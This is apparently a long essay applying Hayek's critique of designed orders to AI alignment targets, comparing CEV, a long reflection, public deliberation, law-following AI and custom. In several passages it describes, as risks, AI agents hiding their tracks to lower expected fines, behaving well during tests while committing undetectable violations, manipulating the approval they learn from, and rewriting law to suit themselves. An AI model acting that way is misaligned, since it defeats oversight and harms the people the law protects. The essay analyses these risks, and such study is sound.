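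Immanent criticism could also give the opposite answer. In the Dred Scott case of 1857, the United States Supreme Court reasoned from the rule protecting property to conclude that Congress could not keep slavery out of the western territories. The method does not settle whether equality or property should give way. Hayek would have chosen equality before the law, since he defined freedom largely by contrast with slavery. But he thought of equality before the law as a rule that applies equally to every responsible person, and slave-owners could accept that while denying that their slaves were responsible persons.

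The method was also very slow. Aristotle mentions people who thought slavery rested on force and was contrary to nature. In the fourth century the bishop Gregory of Nyssa asked what price could buy a human being made in the image of God. His argument used only beliefs that his congregation held, yet nearly 1,400 years passed before Mansfield's judgment. Even then Britain needed an act of Parliament to free the slaves in its colonies, and the United States needed a war. People inside these societies could condemn slavery, but they often had to persuade those who profited from it.

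Extrapolation might have rejected slavery sooner than tradition did. Suppose someone in ancient Athens could have run CEV. Many slave owners believed that some people were slaves by nature, and they would have lost that excuse if they had known more. Others might have wished to be less greedy. CEV would also have consulted the enslaved, whom the Athenian assembly never asked and who would have objected strongly and clearly. Since blocking something should take less agreement than approving it, the enslaved might have prevailed even as a minority.

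An Athenian slave owner who understood everything and didn't care would have been a harder case for extrapolation. Learning more about the terrible conditions for slaves in the silver mines would not have moved him, and he may never have wished to be kinder. Nor can anyone check what extrapolating the Athenians' values would have produced. Modern readers who are sure that the extrapolated Athenians would have condemned slavery may only be imagining Athenians who had come to think like them. The same doubt applies to Yudkowsky's example of Americans of 1800 judging the America of 2000.

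The result would also have depended on whom the designers counted. Yudkowsky's proposal includes every living human, but an Athenian might have thought it natural to consult only citizens, as the assembly did. Someone could have argued to him that selection would produce suspicion of outsiders whether or not they matter less, but he would have needed some reason to take this debunking argument seriously. If he had dismissed it, the procedure would have extrapolated the wishes of the owners and their neighbours and left out the enslaved miners.

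## Procedures and law as targets

An Athenian with a powerful AI could have skipped extrapolation and told it to carry out whatever the assembly voted for. In 427 BC the assembly voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a city that had revolted, and to enslave the women and children. The next day many Athenians regretted it. They voted again and sent a second ship, which arrived just in time to stop the killing. An AI that acted at once on the first vote would have carried it out before the assembly could reverse it.

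Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and following the assembly's decisions are both indirect targets, but only following the assembly is process-based, so an AI with that target has to wait for people to decide.

### Who produces the answer

A target is computed rather than process-based if the AI could find the answer without anyone else doing anything more. An AI that follows a parliament's laws can't know next year's laws until parliament passes them, but an AI that works out what an ideal parliament would pass could do so without waiting for parliament to act.

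An AI told to follow a process can end up following predictions of its results instead, without anyone changing the instruction. Suppose the town with the cemetery tells its AI to follow the decisions of a yearly residents' meeting. After ten years the AI predicts the results so well that the council cancels the meetings and uses the predictions. The residents no longer decide anything, even though the AI's instruction is still to follow their decisions. The predictions will probably get worse as the town changes, and nobody will notice because there are no meetings to check them against.

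Some targets combine the two. An AI that obeys the law takes its rules from people but must work out how an old rule applies to a new case, much as a lawyer predicts what a judge would say. This is less worrying than the cancelled meetings, because courts still hear cases and can contradict the AI.

### Four tests

Hayek's criticism applies to complete systems of values, and a procedure isn't one. But its premises can still count against a procedure, and they suggest what to look for when evaluating one.

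A target consistent with the foresight premise leaves ends open, so that people can come to want things nobody listed. A law against theft does this because it protects someone saving for a boat as well as someone saving for a pilgrimage, whereas an instruction to maximise national income fixes the end in advance.

If people's values are scattered and partly unspoken, as the collection premise holds, a target should use what actual people know and do, but it doesn't have to gather their knowledge in one place. Jurors, for example, can apply their sense of how a reasonable neighbour behaves without writing it down.

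The standpoint premise implies that nobody can check a whole set of values from outside. People find mistakes a few at a time, usually after living with a rule and seeing it clash with something else they care about. Under the deference premise, a discarded rule may also have done some good that nobody had noticed. Both premises are reasons to ask whether people can find and reverse errors, as Athens could because it had a day to notice its mistake and a ship fast enough to undo it.

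If new values keep arising and nobody can check the whole, nobody can know that the search is over, so it also matters whether anyone gets to declare the result final. A court's final judgment settles the case for the parties, but courts can later reconsider the legal question. Homer Plessy, who had challenged segregated railway carriages, lost for good when the United States Supreme Court upheld them in 1896. In 1954 the Court refused to apply the same reasoning to schools.

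The four tests measure only how far a target is exposed to Hayek's charge, so a target can pass all of them and still give terrible answers. The Athenian assembly would do fairly well on them, but it kept slavery. More openness is not always better either, because a procedure that can undo any mistake can also undo any improvement, and most people would like the abolition of slavery to be final.

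### A long reflection

Some philosophers would postpone the choice of humanity's final aims. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), proposes that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophes that could destroy its prospects, then take a long time to work out which future would be best, and only then pursue it. He calls the middle stage the long reflection. Most people would get on with their lives while anyone interested took part in the debate, and humanity would avoid irreversible steps. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), describes a similarly stable world, safe from calamity, in which people have time to debate what a good life is.

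The case for waiting is partly arithmetical. If a good future could last a billion years, 10,000 years of thought would use up 0.001 per cent of it, and even a small improvement in the final choice would be worth far more than that. But this assumes that nothing goes wrong in the meantime, which is why Ord puts safety first. If each century carried a 1 per cent chance that a war or a tyrant would end the reflection, the chance of it lasting 10,000 years would be only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent.

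An AI with this target would have to prevent irreversible choices now and act later on whatever people concluded. The long reflection has an advantage over CEV because living people do the reflecting. They could reach conclusions the AI didn't predict, and those conclusions would be their own decisions.

Deciding which choices are irreversible is harder. The last speakers of a language can't bring it back once they stop teaching it to their children, and a child whose parents chose her personality can't choose to have been someone else. An AI that prevented every such change would have to interfere in ordinary life more than any government has. But if it allowed them all because each affects only a few people, many small changes might together alter humanity beyond recognition.

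A follower of Hayek would have the deeper objection that people find out what they value largely by trying things, and that many of the most informative experiments can't be undone. A community that raised its children in a completely new way would learn something it couldn't have learned through discussion, but it couldn't raise those children again. If humanity stopped taking such steps, it would go on thinking with the values it already had. Ord's proposal allows ordinary change to continue, so the objection applies in full only to a strict version, though a stricter ban would leave people with less new experience to reflect on.

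Somebody would also have to enforce the ban everywhere, since one country that settled other planets or released self-copying machines could determine the future for the rest. Robin Hanson, the economist who warns of cultural drift, has attacked the long reflection partly on this ground. A body strong enough to prevent irreversible changes worldwide would be something like a world government, and it might never agree that the reflection should end. A single worldwide conversation could also erode the cultural differences that he thinks progress depends on. An AI might enforce the ban more reliably than a government, but it would be even harder to remove.

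MacAskill accepts part of this. He wants the world to explore many moral ideas, with free speech and room for societies that live differently. He also describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people must make some institutions permanent to stop anyone from making a whole set of values permanent. The same paradox applies to Hayek, who wanted a constitution that would bind legislators.

The versions differ most over whether the reflection should reach a final verdict on which ends to pursue. Ord hoped it would produce one good enough to stand for all time. To announce such a verdict, people would need to know that no future experience could change their minds. A reflection without an end date avoids this problem but gives the AI no final target. It instead limits what the AI may do while people decide.

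### Asking the public

Public deliberation can start much sooner than a long reflection. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, income and region, what rules an AI should follow. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

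Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, and the researchers kept the statements that every group tended to accept. Each statement's score is roughly the product of the shares of each group that agree. If 95 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of another accept a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.35, or 0.33. If 65 per cent of each group accept it, it scores 0.65 × 0.65, or 0.42, although average support is the same. The method therefore favours statements with support across groups over those popular mainly with one.

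Anthropic merged similar statements and reworded them as principles it could use in training. It then trained one model on these principles and another on the company's own. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and more often described what an AI should do than what it should avoid. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, including age, religion and disability. This is good evidence that a company can use public rules without making its model worse, but weaker evidence that the rules made much difference, since people rated the two models so similarly.

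Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, helps people find a position they can share. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that fair and open discussion could lead people to agree. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts many group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election among them. The members criticise the winning draft, the system revises it, and they vote.

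The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them as clearer and fairer. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, and the revised statements incorporated minority criticisms. A further trial with about 200 people, recruited to resemble the British population, gave similar results. But 56 per cent is a modest lead, and the human mediators were participants rather than professionals. The participants also never spoke to one another, so the experiments left out much of what happens when people deliberate.

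The Habermas Machine wrote statements about British politics, not rules for an AI, but a developer could easily use it to write such rules. It also usefully combines computed and process-based methods. It predicts what people will think of a draft and then asks them, so a wrong prediction leads only to another round of drafting.

OpenAI's 2025 pilot studies for its Model Spec went further in one respect, by asking people from many countries to judge particular answers by a model. This is often easier than stating a principle, since a person who can't define condescension may recognise it at once. OpenAI then adopted some of the proposals and left others out. Such exercises are still exceptions. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), most current methods allow no meaningful public participation and leave developers unaccountable to the public.

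All of these methods use what actual people think, but a sample misses rare views. If one person in 1,000 holds a value, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody who holds it. If one person in a million holds it, the chance is 99.9 per cent. The consensus rule then removes most of the unusual views that remain. This is sensible for rules that will apply to everyone next year, but Hayek thought that new ends begin with a few individuals. If anyone had held such a consultation in 1700, no statement against slavery would have got through.

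Repeating the consultation would help, because a view that failed one year could succeed ten years later. Without repetition, a public constitution is still just a list of values, written by 1,000 people instead of ten, and it can become outdated just as quickly. Citizens would also need the right to reopen questions themselves. In the experiments so far, the company chose when to ask, turned the answers into a form that training could use, and decided what to adopt, so participants can point out an error but only the company can reverse it.

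An AI that helps people deliberate may also influence what they conclude. Koralus worries about AI systems nudging people, which means steering them by how a choice is presented while leaving every option available. For example, an employer can enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out, and many will never look at the form. Koralus argues that large-scale nudging by AI could inhibit the decentralised learning by which people correct one another. He would rather AI systems asked questions that help people think for themselves. An AI mediator that drafts each group's statement has a great deal of power to nudge, especially if millions of groups use the same one.

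Koralus also gives reasons not to exaggerate the danger. Researchers have had to work hard to find framing effects that are large and reliable, and some shrink as people gain experience. He rejects the argument that steering is inevitable because every choice has some frame. Many old cities grew without a planner, and it would be odd to call their layout urban planning. Different groups could likewise use different mediators, or none, and compare their conclusions.

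### Law instead of shared values

Public deliberation can produce rules for an AI, but most countries already have many rules and institutions for changing them. In 2009, after most of his students told him they would like robots that were weak, stupid and easy to kill, Hanson argued that people should worry less about whether future machines have the right values and more about whether machines and people share the same laws.

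Hanson thought this was a mistake and compared it to choosing a country. Someone who had to emigrate would want a country with useful things to buy, work that suited her skills, and protection from theft and violence. She would not choose one by how its people answer surveys about their values, or look for one whose people were short and sickly so that she could look down on them. Likewise, he argued, people should want machines to be able and law-abiding, as they should want immigrants to be, as long as the machines are not vastly more capable than people.

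Hanson thought that once machines far surpass people, the choice becomes more like picking a country to retire to. People will have little to sell, so they mainly need the machines to respect their property. If the machines use the same law to keep the peace among themselves, he expected people to have a long and comfortable future in a strange world. If people owned only 1 per cent of an economy that had grown a thousandfold, they would still own ten times as much as exists today.

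Hanson's proposal is close to Hayek's account of how common rules let strangers cooperate, but extends it to strangers who are not human. It does well on openness because people and machines don't have to agree on goals for the future.

Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, agreed that law would and should get more attention than values, but thought Hanson had missed what his opponents wanted. Two people who each care about their own pleasure have the same values in one sense, but that gives neither a reason to help the other. AI researchers want a machine that cares about people's pleasure, and in principle this would be much better than trading with it. Grace compared what a person can earn from the world economy with what that person would get if pleasing them were the economy's main goal.

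Her argument for law is that people can't tell what a superior intelligence values. A chess player facing a grandmaster can predict losing but not which moves will bring the loss about. Similarly, if a machine does something surprising, people can't tell whether it is pursuing their good in a way they don't understand or pursuing something else. They can much more easily check whether it followed a simple rule.

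Grace pointed out that people already deal with large organisations in this way. A company that promises cheap red paint may find a clever way to make it that poisons a river. Outsiders can establish, with some difficulty, whether the company gave its workers the toilet breaks the law requires, but they have almost no chance of working out whether its break policy is the best possible one by some agreed set of values. Few people stop buying soap because the manufacturer has the wrong attitude, though they may leave a partner who has done every duty but doesn't love them.

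She also objected to the word "we" in discussions of AI safety. Researchers who ask what values "we" should give a machine imagine being the ones who build it, but nearly everyone else will have to trust whoever does. Outsiders can check a promise to obey known rules for themselves, unlike a promise of good values.

Grace's conclusion depends on how power is distributed. She thought an AI's values would probably matter most if it quickly became so powerful that nobody but its programmer had any say. Law would matter more if AI improved in steps and no single system became stronger than the rest of society for a long time. Bostrom's argument for getting the first target right assumes that one AI gains power quickly, and in that case Grace would also stop relying on law. Their disagreement is mostly about how AI will develop, which the tests can't settle.

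### Teaching an AI to obey the law

Legal scholars have since turned the preference for law into design proposals. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose building AI agents to obey human laws, because agents that can do whatever an expert can do with a computer could also commit crimes with one. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the proposal, under which an agent should refuse an illegal act even if it would benefit the person the agent works for. The idea comes from the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. An accountant who falsifies the books on her employer's orders is still responsible, so employers can't easily delegate crimes. An AI that always obeyed its owner would remove that obstacle.

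AI systems are not legal persons, so the law mostly doesn't impose duties on them. Designers can instead have the AI avoid whatever would be illegal if a human did it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* finds some support for this approach in California and New York statutes that refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had committed it. Designers would still have to choose which country's law applies, which areas of law to include, how to interpret them and how much certainty to require. If a German uses an American company's agent, running on a server in Ireland, to buy something from a Brazilian, the laws of all four countries could be relevant.

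Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues that law should guide AI systems as well as penalise their bad behaviour. Others have focused on the penalties. In his example, a customer asks an AI assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a date that turns out to be the day of a famous motor race. The best room costs $1,000, and an equally good one in the next town is much cheaper. The law of agency already covers much of what the assistant needs to know. It should act within its authority, serve the customer rather than the company that built it, and interpret her request in light of what is reasonable and what it knows about her. It should not hack the hotel's booking system to get a discount, even if she wouldn't mind.

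Boeglin also thinks that law is easier to teach than ethics. Philosophers can argue indefinitely about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but a court that gets such a case has to decide it. Law reports contain huge numbers of decided cases. American appeal courts uphold over 90 per cent of trial judgments, which he cites as a sign that lawyers largely agree about what is legal. That figure probably overstates the agreement, because appeal courts usually defer to the trial court on the facts and on matters of judgement.

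Because nobody can obey every law, Boeglin would have AI systems concentrate on serious risks of breaking laws that authorities regularly enforce. The United States has hundreds of thousands of legal provisions, and an agent that checked them all before each act would never do anything. Boeglin also reproduces a decision procedure that O'Keefe sketched in 2022. If an act is clearly illegal, the agent refuses. If it may be illegal, the agent consults a human or AI adviser, weighs the expected legal consequences against the benefit to its user, and then decides.

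Weighing fines in this way is risky for a very capable agent. Suppose an act of doubtful legality would earn the user £50,000 but could lead to a fine of £1 million. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the expected fine is £100,000 and the agent refrains. If the agent can hide its tracks and cut the chance to 1 per cent, the expected fine is £10,000 and it goes ahead, although the act does just as much harm. An agent should therefore weigh how likely an act is to be illegal and ignore the chance of detection.

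Law does well on the four tests because it works roughly as Hayek wanted. Most of it leaves people free to choose their own ends. Ordinary people bring the cases, and legislatures can repeal statutes. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* stresses that disputes test legal rules against the facts, so the rules become more complete as precedents accumulate, whereas developers' own documents did not come from such a process.

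The legal scholars and Hayek disagree about which law to trust most. Nay, in *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, wants AI systems to align with "democratically developed law", which he considers an imperfect record of a society's values but the most democratic one. Boeglin also thinks that statutes have the strongest claim to legitimacy. Hayek admired the common law and distrusted much modern legislation because it directs people towards particular ends. An AI that obeyed every statute would be following many laws that were deliberately designed, such as tax codes and industrial subsidies. But legislators can amend these laws, which they can't do with a utility function that protects itself from change.

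A law-following AI would also obey bad laws. In Boston in the 1850s, it would have refused to help hide people who had escaped from slavery, because the Fugitive Slave Act made that a crime. Boeglin admits that some countries' laws still require discrimination, but he replies that the remedy is to reform the law for everyone and that there is no reason to give AI systems different rules. But reformers have often needed people to break the law. Plessy deliberately sat in the whites' carriage so that the courts would have to consider the rule. If nobody could break a law, society would lose one of its main ways of finding out that the law was wrong.

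This objection is strong against AI systems that enforce the law on others, but much weaker against systems that only obey it. Kolt (2026) warns in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI could make possible "perfect enforcement", in which authorities detect and punish even the smallest offences. People who wanted to challenge a law could be punished before any court had heard them. If AI systems only refused to commit offences themselves, people could still hide a fugitive or sit in a forbidden carriage, but they would have to do so without the machines' help. That may be a serious handicap once machines do most of the work.

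Neither Boeglin nor *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* claims that law is enough. The latter calls legal alignment a "lower bound", since many cruel and stupid things are legal. Boeglin assumes that most AI systems will act as somebody's agent for the foreseeable future, with the user supplying the goals and the law limiting how the AI pursues them. He concedes that the gaps in the law would be much more worrying if AI systems regularly acted on their own behalf.

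### Custom without agreement

Laws are only some of the rules that let strangers live together. Leibo and colleagues, who reject the assumption that rational people would converge on one ethics, want AI systems to follow the much larger body of custom as well. Instead of asking how to align AI with human values, they would ask "How can we live together?" They accept that better information can resolve some disagreements, but think people can only manage those that come from incompatible ways of life.

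Their standard is appropriateness, which means behaving as the situation and the people in it require. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an AI that helps comedians but out of place from one that handles technical support, even if both run on the same model. Much bad behaviour by AI comes from not knowing the situation. An assistant that can't tell whether it is in a library or a casino has to behave as though it were in the library, so it is bland everywhere.

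Leibo and colleagues therefore propose four design principles. AI systems should know much more about their context, including the place, the occasion and people's roles. Communities should be able to shape the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society. The systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval, as people do. Authority over them should be spread among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

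This comes closer to Hayek than any of the other proposals. Leibo and colleagues give their own version of the deference premise. People punish breaking important rules and breaking silly ones in much the same way, so members of a culture can't easily tell which of their rules matter. But Leibo and colleagues expect communities to keep renegotiating their rules, and don't conclude that people should leave old ones alone.

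Appropriateness does well on every test, partly because it requires so little. It sets no ends, relies on the reactions of actual people, and lets no authority settle the question for everyone. Its weakness is that somebody has to speak for each community. If the elders of a village decide how its AI should treat young women, the AI may become one more means of controlling them. Disputes also arise between communities, as when a religious baker won't make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Leibo and colleagues leave these disputes to the courts and other institutions that already deal with them, so custom still needs the support of law.

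Leibo and colleagues also apply their argument to the risk of human extinction. Everyone may agree on preventing it, but any plan raises questions about what people should give up and which parts of human life they must preserve, and some cultures put sacred values above survival. Even with an agreed plan, each country would gain by leaving the others to carry it out. So responding to the emergency that Yudkowsky uses to justify CEV would itself require political agreement. Yudkowsky could reply that a single powerful AI wouldn't have to wait for that agreement, but Leibo and colleagues regard that concentration of power as the main danger.

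A powerful AI could manipulate the approval and disapproval it is supposed to learn from. One proposed remedy is to make this feedback decentralised and robust enough to grow stronger under attack. That would be the right kind of mechanism, but it is far from clear that anyone can build it. An AI that could influence millions of people in different communities at once would remove much of the benefit of having many communities.

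### Law for agents without human limits

Law and custom both developed among beings of roughly equal ability. The abstract of the University of Oxford lecture *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024) argues that the value of governing people by law depends on human limits. People can hold only so much information, are prone to favouritism, and struggle to coordinate in large numbers without rules. Agents without these limits have less reason to value the rule of law. AI might even let people overcome their limits without general rules, which would make the rule of law less useful.

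The argument is difficult for a follower of Hayek, because Hayek's defence of rules starts from human ignorance. An AI that could trace all the consequences of an act would seem to need no rules, and could judge each case on its merits, as Bentham wanted.

General rules would still be useful, partly because the people affected by the AI would still have human limits. If an AI directed every car in a city individually, it would not need red lights, but a pedestrian would still need to know when she could cross. If it decided each year who should have each shop, always weighing everyone's interests correctly, every decision might be better than the one a property rule would have given, but no shopkeeper could plan beyond the end of the year. The foresight premise gives another reason. Even a very capable AI can't weigh values that people have not yet formed, and general rules leave room for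 those values to appear.

These are reasons for people to want the AI to follow rules, but they don't give the AI a reason to follow them. Hanson hoped that machines would obey the law in dealing with people because they needed it among themselves. Kolt makes this more plausible by describing how AI agents will use contracts and courts to pursue their goals. But a group can apply one law to its members and another to outsiders. The United States enforced contracts between its citizens throughout the nineteenth century while it broke many treaties with Native American nations. Machines could likewise need property rights among themselves without needing to respect anyone else's.

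A less independent AI could still evade the law. Kolt expects that highly capable agents might avoid open violations during tests but commit ones that people can't detect. AI systems often recognise when they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. Kolt suggests using AI systems to check one another, and requiring the documents that guide them to put legal compliance first. OpenAI's Model Spec already requires compliance with applicable law, but Claude's constitution doesn't include breaking the law among its absolute prohibitions.

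Perfect obedience to the law might not be enough either, because existing law developed to control individuals and organisations. Kolt worries about billions of rapid decisions that are each harmless but destructive in total. If AI agents made a billion decisions a day that each cost some stranger a tenth of a penny, they would do £1 million of damage daily, but no single victim would lose enough to justify going to court. Judges also rely on ideas such as the "reasonable person" and the "guilty mind", which are difficult to apply to a machine.

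Boeglin thinks people exaggerate this problem. For example, the legal rule that human agents must avoid conflicts of interest still has a purpose even if an AI has no interests of its own, because its developer does and might build in a preference that is hard to detect. Law has also had to deal for centuries with corporations and governments, which have abilities that no individual has. Kolt makes the same comparison but finds it less reassuring, since the law's record with large organisations is mixed. Companies have often helped write the rules meant to restrain them.

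AI systems could do this much more thoroughly. Kolt points out that they can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like those of judges. If they come to do most of this work, telling them to obey the law will amount to telling them to follow their own rules. They might write laws too demanding for any human to follow, or rules that adapt from moment to moment, so that nobody can know them in advance. Some scholars propose giving AI agents legal rights so that they have something to gain from the legal system. Kolt fears that the agents would use those rights to reshape the law, as corporations have.

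This is the cancelled residents' meeting on a larger scale. The target would still be the law, and legislatures might still pass it, but people would have stopped supplying the answers. Nay would reserve lawmaking for humans, who he says should always be "the engine of law-making". He runs a company that sells legal AI, so he is not disinterested, but here his advice goes against the commercial pressure to automate. It is hard to follow in practice. A member of parliament who votes for a 900-page bill that an AI wrote, relying on a summary by the same AI, has formally made a law but has added very little of what she or her constituents know.

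Law and the other process-based targets therefore pass the tests only while people keep doing the work the process assigns them. The results in the table are based on the assumption that people do this work and that the AI can't ignore the outcome.

| Target | Leaves ends open? | Uses what actual people know and do? | Can people find and reverse errors? | Can anyone declare the result final? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
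| Utility function | No | Only what its designers know | Only until the AI can resist changes | Yes, the designers |
| Developer's constitution | Partly | Mainly what the company knows | Yes, while the company can retrain the model | No, but only the company can reopen it |
| CEV | Yes, where predicted wishes vary | Through a model of them | Hardly, once it is running | The AI, in effect, when it acts on an answer |
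| Long reflection | Yes, until the verdict | Yes, though it limits what they can try | Yes, until the first irreversible step | Yes in Ord's version, no if it has no end date |
| Public deliberation, as tried so far | Only if repeated | Yes, from a small sample | People can find them, but the company must act | The company |
| Law | Mostly | Yes, through cases and elections | Yes, often slowly | Only for the parties to a case |
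| Custom and appropriateness | Yes | Yes, through everyday reactions | Yes, unless the AI manipulates the reactions | No |

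## Is choosing the procedure itself an act of design?

Suppose the town with the cemetery tells its AI to do whatever the residents vote for. Before anyone can vote, somebody has to decide whether a woman who has moved away may vote about her parents' graves, how to count the votes, and when the town may reopen the question. Critics can object that designers who choose a process-based target have only moved the fatal conceit up a level, since they still claim to know how people should decide, even if they no longer claim to know what people value. If the designers ask the residents to choose the procedure, they need a procedure for that choice too, and so on without end, which is the regress objection.

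### Counting the same votes three ways

The procedure alone can determine the result. Suppose the town has 100 voters choosing among a road through the cemetery, a tunnel under it, and no road.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Road | Tunnel | No road |
| 35 | No road | Tunnel | Road |
| 25 | Tunnel | No road | Road |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the town builds the road, which has 40 first choices. If the town eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and holds a run-off, the 25 people who wanted the tunnel switch to no road, which wins by 60 votes to 40. If the town compares the options in pairs, the tunnel wins, because it beats the road by 60 to 40 and beats no road by 65 to 35.

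Voting on the voting method doesn't help. If people prefer whichever method gives them the result they want, they will rank the three methods as they rank the three results. Whichever method the town then uses to choose among them will win.

Yudkowsky wrote that something similar could happen with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), since different reasonable choices of its initial dynamic, or starting procedure, might lead to different final procedures, each the best by its own standard. The AI could check whether one stood out. If none did, he thought any of them would do, as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. That is reasonable if every endpoint is tolerable. But families with graves in the path of the road would not find all three of the town's results tolerable, and whoever picks the counting method decides which one they get.

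### Hayek's own constitution

Critics made much the same objection to Hayek, whose 1944 book *The Road to Serfdom* warned that economic planning leads to tyranny. In 1947 the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott allowed that planning to prevent planning might do less harm than planning itself, but he thought both came from the same style of politics. He distrusted any politics that starts from a doctrine instead of a society's own habits, and he saw Hayek's book as a doctrine. In a 1982 essay available from the Online Library of Liberty, the philosopher John Gray counts Oakeshott among the critics whose objections are more fundamental than the usual complaints about Hayek's theory of justice.

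Hayek later wrote a plan of his own in some detail. In the third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he argues that the US Constitution failed to limit government because it let the same body make general laws and direct the government's daily work. His model constitution divides these jobs between two assemblies. The Governmental Assembly would resemble an ordinary parliament, with parties and regular elections, but could coerce citizens only by enforcing laws that it had no power to change.

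The Legislative Assembly would make those laws. People would vote for its members once in their lives, in the year they turned 45, choosing among others of the same age. Members would serve a single fifteen-year term and then become lay judges or hold similar posts, so that they never had to please a party. A court would settle disputes between the assemblies, often by ruling that nobody had the power in question.

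Hayek's model constitution goes well beyond limiting government. He wanted the public to support local clubs for each age group, which people might join at 18, so that they would know whom to trust when they voted at 45. He thought the clubs would be more attractive if men joined with women about two years younger, and worked out how to arrange this without legal discrimination. In Cato Unbound's *Making Sense of Hayek on Spontaneous Order* (2009), Bruce Caldwell, who has traced the growth of Hayek's theory of cultural evolution, calls the model constitution "as bald an example of rationalist constructivism as ever existed", a description that seems to fit at least the clubs.

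Hayek had a partial defence. He said he was not proposing the scheme for present use and did not want any country with a firm constitutional tradition to adopt it. He was thinking of countries that had copied democratic institutions without the unwritten beliefs that made them work elsewhere, and of international bodies that should have power only to forbid. Whoever wrote a new country's constitution would have to write those beliefs down. This is an odd recommendation from someone who thought that people follow many rules they can't state. A designer could give the same reason for writing down values for a machine that has no customs of its own.

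Hayek saw no need to discuss how people should adopt or amend a constitution, which is the part that matters most to the regress objection. But he thought the regress ends in shared opinion and needs no first decision. He called it a superstition that some unlimited power must stand behind every law. In his view, a government never starts from nothing, because people support it expecting it to enforce the opinions about right and wrong they already hold. Residents of a town, for example, may accept the result of a town meeting simply because the town has always held one. This is a good answer for old institutions but a much weaker one for CEV, since there is no established opinion about how an AI should combine the wishes of eight billion people.

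### When to pave the paths

The lawyer Timothy Sandefur thinks Hayek's critique rests on an unsound distinction between made and grown orders. In a 2009 essay for Cato Unbound, the libertarian Cato Institute's online magazine, he argues that whether an order counts as made or grown depends on how broadly the observer looks. When an executive imposes a new way of handling paperwork, his staff see a made order, but someone looking at the whole economy sees one of the many experiments that make up a grown order.

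Hayek wrote that judges may deliberately improve the law, but that the system "as a whole" is still not their design. Sandefur replies that nobody designs anything as a whole, because even the most ambitious planner borrows from experience. He cites a dispute over the US Constitution. Judge Richard Posner described it as a written plan by experts, and the economist Donald Boudreaux answered that its framers had kept the English common law. Sandefur thinks both were right. By the same reasoning, CEV is a plan for the whole world and also one more contribution to a long exchange of ideas. Yudkowsky says he started thinking along these lines after reading a Greg Egan novel.

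Sandefur's best example is a university campus. An architect asks where to put the paths, and a follower of Hayek advises him to wait a year, see where the students walk, and pave there. A year later the follower tells him to wait again, because there are new students with different timetables. He gives the same advice every year, and it is always consistent with Hayek's principles, so the architect never finds out when to pave.

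Others thought the distinction between grown and designed orders could survive. Caldwell says he knows a grown order when he sees one, such as millions of people feeding Paris without anyone planning it, but that is little help in disputed cases. diZerega, in *Comment on Timothy Sandefur's "Some Problems with Spontaneous Order"*, accepts some criticisms of Hayek's ethics but argues that Sandefur misunderstands what a spontaneous order is. John Hasnas, in *Four Solutions to Sandefur's Problems* (Cato Unbound, 2009), thinks the difficulty is rather easily resolved. According to the magazine's summary, his test is whether an order has a final decision maker.

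Hasnas's test works well on the campus. Nobody decides where the paths go while students are wearing them into the grass, but the architect decides where to pave, although students can still cut across the grass. Taking a broader view doesn't change either fact, or the fact that a running CEV would have the final decision on anything it acted on.

Sandefur also argues that calling an order designed gives no reason to oppose it. He thinks Hayek's advice to reformers amounts to little more than "be careful", and Caldwell agrees that Hayek gave no criteria for deciding when to change a grown order. In a later reply in Cato Unbound, *The Light “Between the Lines” Is Doing All the Work*, Sandefur declines to blame Hayek for the model constitution. He thinks people can avoid constructivism only by concluding that they already live in the best of all possible worlds.

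### Rules and results

Long before he wrote the model constitution, Hayek tried to explain what kind of design he accepted. In an early essay that Caldwell quotes, he was willing to use the word "planning" for two activities. People can plan general rules that apply to everyone and leave each person to decide what to do and how to earn a living. Or a central body can plan what each person does, which requires knowledge that no planner has. Choosing rules requires much less knowledge. If the town had settled on a counting method fifty years before anyone thought of the road, nobody could have known which residents the method would help.

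*Spontaneous Growth, Use of Reason, and Constitutional Design* (Servant, 2018) also defends Hayek's consistency. Servant argues from Hayek's texts that his view that institutions should grow without conscious design complements his view that a good society needs a consciously designed constitution. Many commentators have seen a contradiction between the two.

Caldwell adds that proposing a rule is different from selecting it. Anyone may propose a constitution, and people learn whether it works by trying it. He admits that Hayek's model constitution went considerably beyond the piecemeal changes Hayek normally approved of. Caldwell's defence assumes that people can try other rules and abandon those that fail, which might not be possible under an AI that acted for all humanity at once.

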